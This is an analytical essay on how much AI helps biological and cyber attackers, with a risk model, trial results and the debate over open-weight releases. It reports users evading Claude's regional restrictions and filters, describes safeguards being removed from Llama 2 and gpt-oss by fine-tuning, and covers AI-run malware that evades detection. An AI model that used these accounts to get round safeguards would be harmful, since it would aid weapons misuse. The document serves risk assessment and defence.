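Aum's change of plan also shows that attackers choose between weapons. If AI made biological and chemical weapons easier by the same factor, chemical weapons would still be the easier option, and a group like Aum might make no more biological attempts than before. For people who only want to kill, how much AI helps with biological weapons matters less than whether those weapons become easier than the alternatives.

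### Did the internet lead to more attacks?

No surge of deadly biological attacks followed the spread of the internet, which is a natural precedent for AI because it gave far more people access to scientific information. The United States has not had a worse biological attack in the 25 years since the anthrax letters, although it now has many more trained biologists.

This is weak evidence against the idea that information is the main obstacle. Suppose that before the internet, attacks as deadly as the anthrax letters happened once every 25 years on average. If the internet had no effect, the chance of no such attack in the next 25 years would be 37%. If it doubled the rate, the chance would still be 14%. So 25 years without an attack is only about 2.7 times as likely if the internet had no effect as it is if the internet doubled the rate.

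Counts of attempts would be more informative than counts of deaths, but the available figures use different definitions. Righetti cites a historical survey of 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons during the twentieth century, and a database that lists 130 attempts to obtain biological agents. Neither figure shows whether attempts became more common as the internet spread.

Many plots also never become public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he consulted believed that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek site Enikos that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many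 the plotters abandoned because the work was too hard.

### Scientists using Claude for dual-use research

No AI-assisted biological attack appears to be on the public record. Transformer reported early in 2026 that none had happened. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* said there was no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. That statement doesn't cover a person who uses a chatbot for help.

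The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. The first case involved *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property.

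| Research | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | Later helped edit the research findings | Blocked the original grant application |
| Avian influenza in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
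| Venom peptides for new medicines | Helped build a database and a design program | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesign of several toxins | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya work, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. Military institutes also study pathogens for defence, and outsiders can't check the purpose of this work because Anthropic withheld the names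 of the institutions and countries.

There are still good reasons for suspicion. The users evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and one told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic also points out that users who openly state malicious aims tend to be unsophisticated, whereas a capable weapons programme would make its requests look like medical work. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

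The headline's "blocked" is only partly accurate. The safeguards stopped the chikungunya application and kept the influenza researcher on models that Anthropic says provided limited, mostly clerical help. In the last three cases, Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic banned the accounts. The filters let the orthopoxvirus application through because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a virus. Anthropic says the filters mostly did not block the venom and toxin work because they were designed to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds.

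These users were working scientists, which fits Filippa Lentzos's view that AI mainly strengthens people who are already capable. But they got help with editing, planning, data analysis and drafting, which any biologist might want. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search doesn't show whether Claude helped more with the risky projects.

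### A terrorist group that used AI for conventional weapons

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published evidence from 57 interviews she conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the movement's main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, identify captured equipment, improve explosives and review operations afterwards.

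The group organised its use of AI. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained commanders to use it between 2023 and 2025, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions set up units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. This suggests that some violent people have the patience to learn from AI. But ordinary fighters generally had no access, so AI strengthened an existing hierarchy rather than giving individuals new powers.

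Juelich told AFP that militants had long used the internet, and that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. This is the argument that AI can act as a tutor, and accounts from people who used AI for violence now support it.

The accounts don't show how much AI helped. Former members said it helped them produce larger explosions and taught them to send 20 fighters where they had once sent 200. But an armed group might also learn to send fewer fighters after heavy losses, and the study had no comparison group. AI's advice could also be disastrous. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one faction using AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

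Some former members said the group had considered weapons capable of mass casualties, but its use of AI remained conventional. Like Aum, it concentrated on weapons it could already make work. Juelich sees the enthusiasm for AI as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. That warning is reasonable, but the evidence so far is that AI increased the group's interest in AI and not its interest in biology.

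### Why AI-assisted attacks appeared first in computing

Cyber misuse has a much longer record, with identifiable victims. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks with considerable autonomy. Anthropic said that by September 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

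A Russian espionage group used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In another case, a criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in the wider operation.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and most criminals may get much less from AI. Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and found that criminals were struggling to gain much from AI tools. According to Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026), coding assistants helped skilled users most, and chatbots' safeguards limited some harmful uses. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite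 rise of AI tools* also attributes the small effect to a shortage of technical skill. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's cases, because forums contain many ordinary offenders while a company's investigators look for exceptional ones.

AI has contributed to real thefts and espionage, while the biological cases involve research of uncertain purpose. This contrast counts against the claim that AI currently helps biological misuse more than every other kind. One reason for the difference is that an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas a weapon has to work in the physical world. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the rocket's field test apparently failed, and the group returned within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

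However, counting cases is a poor way to compare uplift, because cyberattacks are much more common even without AI. If there were 10,000 serious cyberattacks a year and one serious biological attempt every two years, and attackers used AI in a tenth of each, there would be 3,000 AI-assisted cyberattacks over three years and an average of 0.15 AI-assisted biological attempts. Even if AI were equally useful for both, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no AI-assisted biological attempts in that time.

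### What a lack of attacks can and can't show

No AI-assisted attack is known, which rules out some alarming possibilities. If chatbots had made biological weapons easy for anyone who wanted one, several years of widespread access would probably have produced at least one serious public case. Enikos reported that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the New York Times that chatbots' net effect on current biological risk was relatively limited.

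It is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in risk. With one serious attempt every two years, AI could double the chance of success without anyone noticing for decades. Attackers may also need months or years to learn, so an attempt that began with a 2026 model might not be visible yet.

AI companies can't fill this gap with their own records. Each company sees only the use of its own products, and Anthropic found users moving to competitors' models when Claude refused to help. Anthropic also chose which activity to search, and it hasn't published enough about the total number of biology users for others to calculate a rate of misuse.

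Safeguards make the record of misuse harder to interpret. When a filter detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which can give less help, according to Anthropic. If few people then misuse Fable 5, this might be because the filter works, because the model wouldn't have helped them much anyway, or because few people wanted to misuse it. People who don't try because they expect a refusal leave no record.

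Trials can't easily replace this missing evidence, because they have to use harmless proxies. According to The Irish Times, cyber capabilities are easier to assess because researchers can test them in digital environments.

### Turning uplift into expected deaths

To estimate the danger from such limited evidence, researchers break it into parts and estimate each one:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of success × deaths if an attempt succeeds

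AI could change any of these by persuading more people to try, making them more likely to succeed or helping them produce something deadlier. If it changes only the chance of success, the extra expected deaths equal the original expected deaths multiplied by (risk ratio − 1). A risk ratio of 2 therefore doubles the expected deaths.

Righetti used this approach to model attacks in which "lone wolves" make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He defines lone wolves as individuals or groups of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

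Righetti's main scenario involves a hypothetical AI that raises the share of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory by ten percentage points. The AI could also help them write attack plans that worried a panel of experts. Righetti assumes that nobody adds further safeguards in response.

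The table shows his rounded inputs for three groups of people, with the figure for the AI scenario after each arrow. The last row is the product of the inputs.

| Input | Doctorate in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degree | Everyone else considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
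| Could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a capable attempt | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 4.4% | 0.07% → 1.3% |

For example, if 1% of 20 million STEM graduates could make a virus, that is 200,000 people. If a third of them, about 66,000, could also manage the remaining steps, and 0.03 per million try each year, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 0.2%. If AI raises the number of capable graduates to 726,000 and doubles the share who try, the chance rises to 4.4%.

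Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of a release of 0.9% without AI and 6.9% with it. Righetti assumes that one release in five would become an epidemic, partly because it is hard to know in advance how well a virus would spread. This makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it.

His published estimates, 0.15% and 1.0%, differ from this simple multiplication because he ran simulations in which each input could vary. His summary table also labels the 67% and 33% as the chance of being caught or stopped, but the main text gives similar figures as success rates. Treating them as success rates brings the calculation closer to his result.

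An epidemic in the model kills around 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 in the AI scenario. The 14,000 figure is only a rough guide, because its range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. It is also the simulations' median, and a few extremely deadly outcomes would pull the average well above it.

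### Where the increase comes from

In the model, AI makes the groups without doctorates more capable and also doubles the share of them who try. The operational success rates don't change, although the scenario includes an AI that helps with operations.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters. These figures use the rounded inputs above:

| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
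|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's inputs | 0.17% | 1.4% | 7.9 |
| AI doesn't increase the share who try | 0.17% | 0.8% | 4.7 |
| A tenth as many people try, with or without AI | 0.017% | 0.14% | 7.9 |
| AI only raises laboratory success, by 1.42 times in every group | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1.4 |

Much of the increase therefore depends on AI making more people want to try. Righetti's reasoning is plausible, since someone who expects to succeed in three months is more likely to start than someone who expects to fail after a year. But no uplift trial measures this effect.

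If a tenth as many people try, both with and without AI, AI still multiplies the risk by the same amount, but the risk it adds is ten times smaller. People who accept every trial result could therefore still disagree about the danger because they disagree about how many people have the motive to try. Righetti considers this number especially hard to estimate. He compared his estimate with past plots and with attempts to assassinate American presidents. Some forecasters gave figures as high as 100 per million for STEM graduates, more than 3,000 times his own.

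The last row applies 1.42, the best estimate from the trial by Hong and colleagues, to everyone. Righetti didn't have this estimate when he built the model. Using it for everyone is generous because no laboratory trial has measured uplift for people with doctorates, but it may be too low for newer models. In Righetti's scenario, AI makes STEM graduates 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, a gain of ten percentage points. The largest gain compatible with the trial's main result was about seven points, which suggests that mid-2025 models fell well short of the AI in his scenario.

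The model also departs from Amodei's suggestion that skilled people may be less likely to want mass murder. Righetti assumes people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates, because he thinks they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Ivins is an obvious example. On his inputs, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk without AI but 18% with it. The risk shifts towards novices, even though they are less likely to have the motive, because there are many more of them.

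Righetti finds that large uplift is harder to achieve because most people give up. He assumes that of those who put in a month of effort, only 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year. Among STEM graduates, success without AI would come mainly from the few who persist longest. An AI that helps only after a year of work would reach few attackers, so to provide large uplift it would have to make people competent within about three to six months.

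The model leaves out states, larger groups and attacks with non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so it could understate the total biological risk from AI even if every input were right.

### What the forecasters agreed on

Several of the inputs draw on a 2025 survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. The median expert gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months' effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. The answers, combined with the forecasts of how long people would persist, imply an overall success rate of about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for people with biology doctorates.

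Even without the most extreme answers, the individual forecasts of laboratory success behind those averages differed by factors of hundreds or more. The median expert gave STEM graduates about a 10% chance of obtaining the necessary genetic material if screening wasn't mandatory, but a large group gave much higher figures, some citing private tests of the screening systems. Experts may have disagreed on this question partly because some had seen evidence that others hadn't.

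Righetti also asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his analysis and give their own figures. Their middle estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own. Reading his analysis may have influenced their figures, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if they hadn't seen it.

Forecasts of rare events are difficult to check. Ten years without an epidemic would be consistent with a forecast of a 1% yearly chance, for example, but would do little to confirm it. The trial by Hong and colleagues provided a more useful check, because forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. They were predicting results in a supervised laboratory, not terrorism, but the larger risk estimates depend partly on laboratory skill.

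Experts also disagree about how soon an attack might come. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times he anticipated a major AI-related disruption or potentially a "societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He didn't give a probability, so his prediction can't be compared with Righetti's. In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said scientists had reached no consensus on the level of risk.

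### When equal uplift justifies unequal concern

Biological attacks could deserve more attention than other crimes even if AI raises the chance of success by the same proportion for all of them, because that increase adds more deaths where the expected toll is already higher. Righetti puts the toll of lone-wolf epidemics without AI at 2,000 deaths a year, so making success 1.42 times as likely would add 840. For a crime with an expected toll of 20 deaths a year, it would add about 8.

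The conclusion depends on the starting figure of 2,000 deaths a year. The anthrax letters killed five people, an average of 0.2 a year over 25 years. If the starting figure were 0.2 instead, the same uplift would add less than one death a decade. People who rely on the historical record and people who rely on epidemic models can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same trial.

Neither starting figure is obviously right. The record of attacks contains no deliberate modern epidemic, so an average of past deaths leaves out the outcome people fear most. A model can include it, but only by assigning probabilities to events nobody has observed. A sensible estimate should give some weight to the possibility of an epidemic without treating 2,000 deaths a year as a measured fact.

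The size of the uplift matters even if the starting figure is right. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his main scenario at roughly $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At the same value per death, the 840 additional deaths would amount to about $7 billion. Either figure might justify precautions, but only the larger one meets OpenAI's definition, and it depends on AI being far more helpful in the laboratory than the mid-2025 models were.

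## The dual-use argument for open-weight models

Whether AI is a special biological danger matters most when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. People who favour publishing often argue that open-weight models are general dual-use tools, like computers and search engines. Those also help criminals, but societies keep them open because the legitimate uses are worth far more. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models should first prove that the models add to the risk.

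*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how open models benefit society. (A foundation model is a large model, such as an LLM, that people adapt to many purposes.) A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to a developer. Scientists can study how an open model works and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. A small firm can build on an open model instead of spending millions of dollars to train one.

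Openness also lets people other than the developer decide what a model may do. This matters in biology because company filters block a lot of legitimate work. A virologist whose requests Claude blocks can use an open model without asking permission, and so can a team designing vaccines or better DNA screening.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits have limits, since some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models learn less from their users. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models and so had an interest in the outcome.

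One weakness in the comparison with search engines is that a search company can remove a page from its results, but a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them. In that respect, an open model is more like a book that thousands of people already own. Societies also allow the sale of most books, but they can't justify this by saying they could correct a mistake later.

### Measuring only the added risk

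The demand for proof of added risk needs a method, and Kapoor and colleagues proposed one with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk there would be without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
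6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the new ones. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and existing defences are poor. The method can therefore support arguments for or against openness.

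For biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited the 2024 RAND and OpenAI trials, which found no significant gain over using the internet alone. The fourth step would look different today because Anthropic's trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written tasks, although the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't find that more novices finished the work with AI.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't determine whether a developer should release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

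The US government took up the idea in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) was a report that President Biden had ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce. Its background chapter, NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
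- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

Together the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the internet, 4% with the best open model available and 5% with a closed model whose filters sometimes fail. A new open model that raises the chance to 6% triples it compared with the internet, but its marginal risk is only one percentage point over the closed model. NTIA recognized that developers might exploit this, and warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

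NTIA (2024) concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the Biden administration to monitor the risks while leaving the open models of 2024 unrestricted, and said that its report gives relatively little insight into later models.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may appear only after their release. Even then, proof is hard to get because most trials are too small to detect even a doubling of a low success rate. With so little evidence, whether a model is released depends largely on who has to prove what. A rule that required proof of harm would allow the release of a model that doubled the risk if nobody could pay for a trial large enough to detect the increase. Requiring proof of safety would be just as hard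 to satisfy and would block many harmless releases.

### Why release is different from access

Both sides agree that publishing weights is irreversible. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but people who have downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on. When Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying research, it could ban their accounts. It knew about them only because their requests passed through its computers, and the developer of an open model would not normally see such requests.

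Some use of open-weight models could still be monitored. Reflection AI's Beam has about 501 billion parameters, which would fill roughly 250 gigabytes of memory even in a compact four-bit form, so many users will rent computers to run it. Companies that host models for customers know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to monitor use. That wouldn't cover someone who rents a general-purpose server or owns a powerful enough machine.

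People can also remove an open model's refusals. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, from beginners to graduate students in biology, one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests about a dangerous virus, but the other, whose safeguards developers had removed, nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed for a complete plan, though the researchers judged that one came very close.

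The exercise showed that safeguards on an open model could be removed. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show that the altered model helped anyone more than a search engine would have. Gopal and colleagues still concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. An experiment with Llama 2 could give little support to that forecast.

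One proposal would make developers legally liable for misuse that causes damage above a set threshold. Liability would make a developer take account of harm to others, but it could also work as a ban. A small laboratory can't insure itself against a pandemic, and much open software might never have appeared if volunteers had needed insurance against its worst possible use.

Another reply is that keeping the weights closed may achieve little. Many of the questions a novice would ask, such as why some cells have died, are harmless on their own, and a closed model will answer them for anyone. If the danger comes from this ordinary laboratory help, closed weights protect people only to the extent that the company can spot a suspicious pattern across the questions. Closed weights matter more if the danger comes from a smaller set of openly hazardous requests, because filters can stop more of those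 and releasing the weights means losing the filters.

The harm added by an irreversible release can also be limited if another developer would soon have released a similar model. Suppose a release adds ten expected deaths a month, and another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later. The earlier release then adds about 60 expected deaths in total, even if people keep using the weights for decades. This estimate would be too low if the first release encouraged the second, for instance by pressuring competitors to keep up.

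### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because users can alter an open model, testing only the published version misses part of the risk. OpenAI tried to address this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to refuse almost no requests, without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biology and web browsing, and kept the altered version private.

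| Compared with | How the altered gpt-oss did in biology |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed o3 model, with refusals removed | One point better on one internal test, worse on the rest; about equal on SecureBio's tests |
| DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better on average on SecureBio's tests |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers about biological threats; worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

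On most tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but not substantially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed that even the altered model fell short of the "High" level.

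Two of the comparisons are unfair in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had its refusals removed, which the public can't use. They chose that version as an upper limit on what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary one, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look less risky relative to closed models than it may be. They also gave the rival open models no hostile training, so those models' true worst case was probably higher than the tests showed, which makes gpt-oss's lead over them look larger than it was.

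The study tested only models, not people using them, so it did not measure uplift. OpenAI inferred that the risk was low because the scores were lower than those of o3, which it had judged to be below "High". This gave little reassurance about the next generation, since in July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

The hostile training improved performance much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and using the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and browsing hardly helped. Removing the safeguards therefore released more hidden ability in biology, because OpenAI had chosen to guard biology more closely. This doesn't mean that the model was better at biology than at cyberattacks.

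### Beam and the missing comparison group

Reflection AI also tested Beam with human users, in a trial it published in November 2026. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from another company, without knowing which they had. They could use only the model, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 indicators of a workable protocol.

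| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1. If participants were randomly assigned to models, that person could just as easily have been in the Beam group, which would then have had the higher mean. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and says the difference isn't statistically significant, but still sees evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

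Reflection AI also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this, because nobody in it worked without a model. The Kimi user's 56 would look like a serious warning if ten similar people with only the internet had all scored zero, but it would look like the work of an unusually able person if one of them had scored 60.

The low scores limit how large the average uplift in this sample could have been. Since nobody can score below zero, it can't have exceeded 6.6 points with Kimi or 0.4 with Beam, whatever a control group would have scored. A typical novice with five hours evidently got almost nowhere. But the danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, and an average doesn't show individual results. If one novice in ten could write a strong plan with Beam, a trial with ten users would still include no such novice 35% of the time.

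Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Beam refuses dangerous biology requests far more often than most open models do, and Reflection AI doesn't report removing those refusals for the trial. If Beam was still refusing requests during the trial, its low score may partly reflect safeguards that someone who downloads the weights can remove with further training. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had no human participants, but it addressed this problem.

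Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating is defensible by that definition, because Beam led the pathogen test by only 0.3 percentage points and its other scores were within the range of existing models. But it is weak evidence about absolute risk, since Beam could give dangerous help and still be rated "Limited" if a comparable model such as Kimi K3 were equally dangerous. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

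### How small increases add up

Comparing each new model with those already public creates a baseline that moves. Suppose that a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task, and that each release raises it by a tenth over the model before:

| Releases | Chance of success | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.2% | 1.1× | 1.1× |
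| 5 | 3.2% | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| 8 | 4.3% | 1.1× | 2.1× |
| 10 | 5.2% | 1.1× | 2.6× |

Every developer in the table could truthfully say that its model added only a little risk, yet ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to a high or critical level without any obvious jump.

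Trials are also much worse at detecting the small rise from one model to the next than the total rise. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2%, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group. It would need only about 530 in each to detect the full rise from 2% to 5.2%. If researchers compare each model only with its predecessor, they'll probably never find a significant difference. Comparing it with a fixed starting point makes the trial cheaper and measures the total rise, which matters more.

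The moving baseline is still useful to a developer deciding whether to publish one model, because it shows what that developer's own choice will change. If nine rivals are going to publish similar models regardless, holding one back may make almost no difference, because an attacker will download another. A government making a rule for all ten developers can affect the whole rise, so it should measure from the start. Pollution raises the same problem, since each factory can correctly say that closing it alone wouldn't clean the river.

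OpenAI's "High" level partly avoids this problem because it compares models with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Reflection AI's rating has no fixed baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with any baseline. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because later training by users can weaken a model's safeguards, so it recommends explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. But it would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. An open model slightly less capable than a dangerous closed one would then face less scrutiny, even though its developer couldn't monitor users or withdraw it.

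### How far behind are open models?

NTIA recommended tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. Closed models give early warning of what will later be available without controls, and the delay is the time governments and laboratories have to prepare.

On SecureBio's general test of molecular biology, open models caught up with GPT-5.5 within about seven months. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% in April 2026, and by November the open model Kimi K3 had scored 59.3%. Open models may not have caught up on human pathogens, where GPT-5.5 scored higher than the best of them, though on a different version of the test. The seven-month estimate is rough because it compares only a few models, and it would be too short if GPT-5.5 had refused questions it could have answered.

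In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If open models were also seven months behind on that kind of help, they would match it around January 2027, and no company could put the safeguards back. The molecular biology test doesn't establish the same lag for that kind of help, since the skills that worried Anthropic involve planning and judgement over long projects. But it does suggest that keeping the best models closed may provide protection for months rather than years.

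Defences that don't depend on a model's developer matter more as the delay shortens. Mandatory screening of DNA orders, for example, works the same way whether a customer has used Claude, an open model or a textbook.

### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

The strongest form of the dual-use argument is that helpful and harmful biology are the same knowledge, so a society must either accept some misuse or give up the benefits. It would not face that choice if a developer could leave the most hazardous material out of a model's training data and still publish a good general biology assistant.

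Safeguards added after training teach a model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in its weights. If the material is filtered out of the training data, somebody would have to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. People who doubt the case for restrictions can still want to make open models safer. Casper and Peppin were among the researchers who found the case for AI biorisk unproven in 2024, and Stella Biderman, another member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

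OpenAI tried a milder measure, with discouraging results. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

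This shows that halving some biology data had no substantial effect. It is poor evidence about the effect of removing a narrow set of dangerous documents altogether, because a model can still learn a fact from half as many pages. The two models also differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if reducing the biology data had so little effect, an attacker may not gain much by adding more. But they also list adding the filtered documents back as one way someone might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

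Filtering has two other weaknesses. First, a model with web access can look up what was filtered out of its training data, and browsing was one of the main reasons the altered gpt-oss improved in biology. Filtering would therefore work best for knowledge that is also hard to find online. Second, only one capable person has to undo the filtering. Most novices couldn't retrain a large model, but they could download a version somebody else had retrained, as people already do with models whose refusals others have removed.

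How well filtering works depends on where AI's help comes from. Some of it may come from a small body of specialised knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Developers could leave that knowledge out of the training data with little effect on most scientists, and the few who need it could apply to use a closed model. The benefits of open models for hospitals, small firms and most laboratories would then be no reason to release the hazardous knowledge.

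But much of the help may instead come from explaining cell culture and working out why an experiment failed. Filtering can't remove that help without making the model useless for ordinary biology. Ren and colleagues found a close correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge, which fits this second possibility but can't show what filtering would do. Beam doesn't settle the question either. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from its training material, and says future models will have filtering tailored to individual harms.

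Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the hazardous material in its training data and one without. They would give a skilled team a fixed budget to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered model, then have novices use both models on a harmful proxy task and a matched benign one. If the filtered model helped much less than the unfiltered one with the proxy, but about as much with the benign task, the all-or-nothing argument would fail for that kind of hazard. If filtering reduced help with neither task, or with both equally, publishing the weights would mean accepting the dangerous uses along with the good ones.
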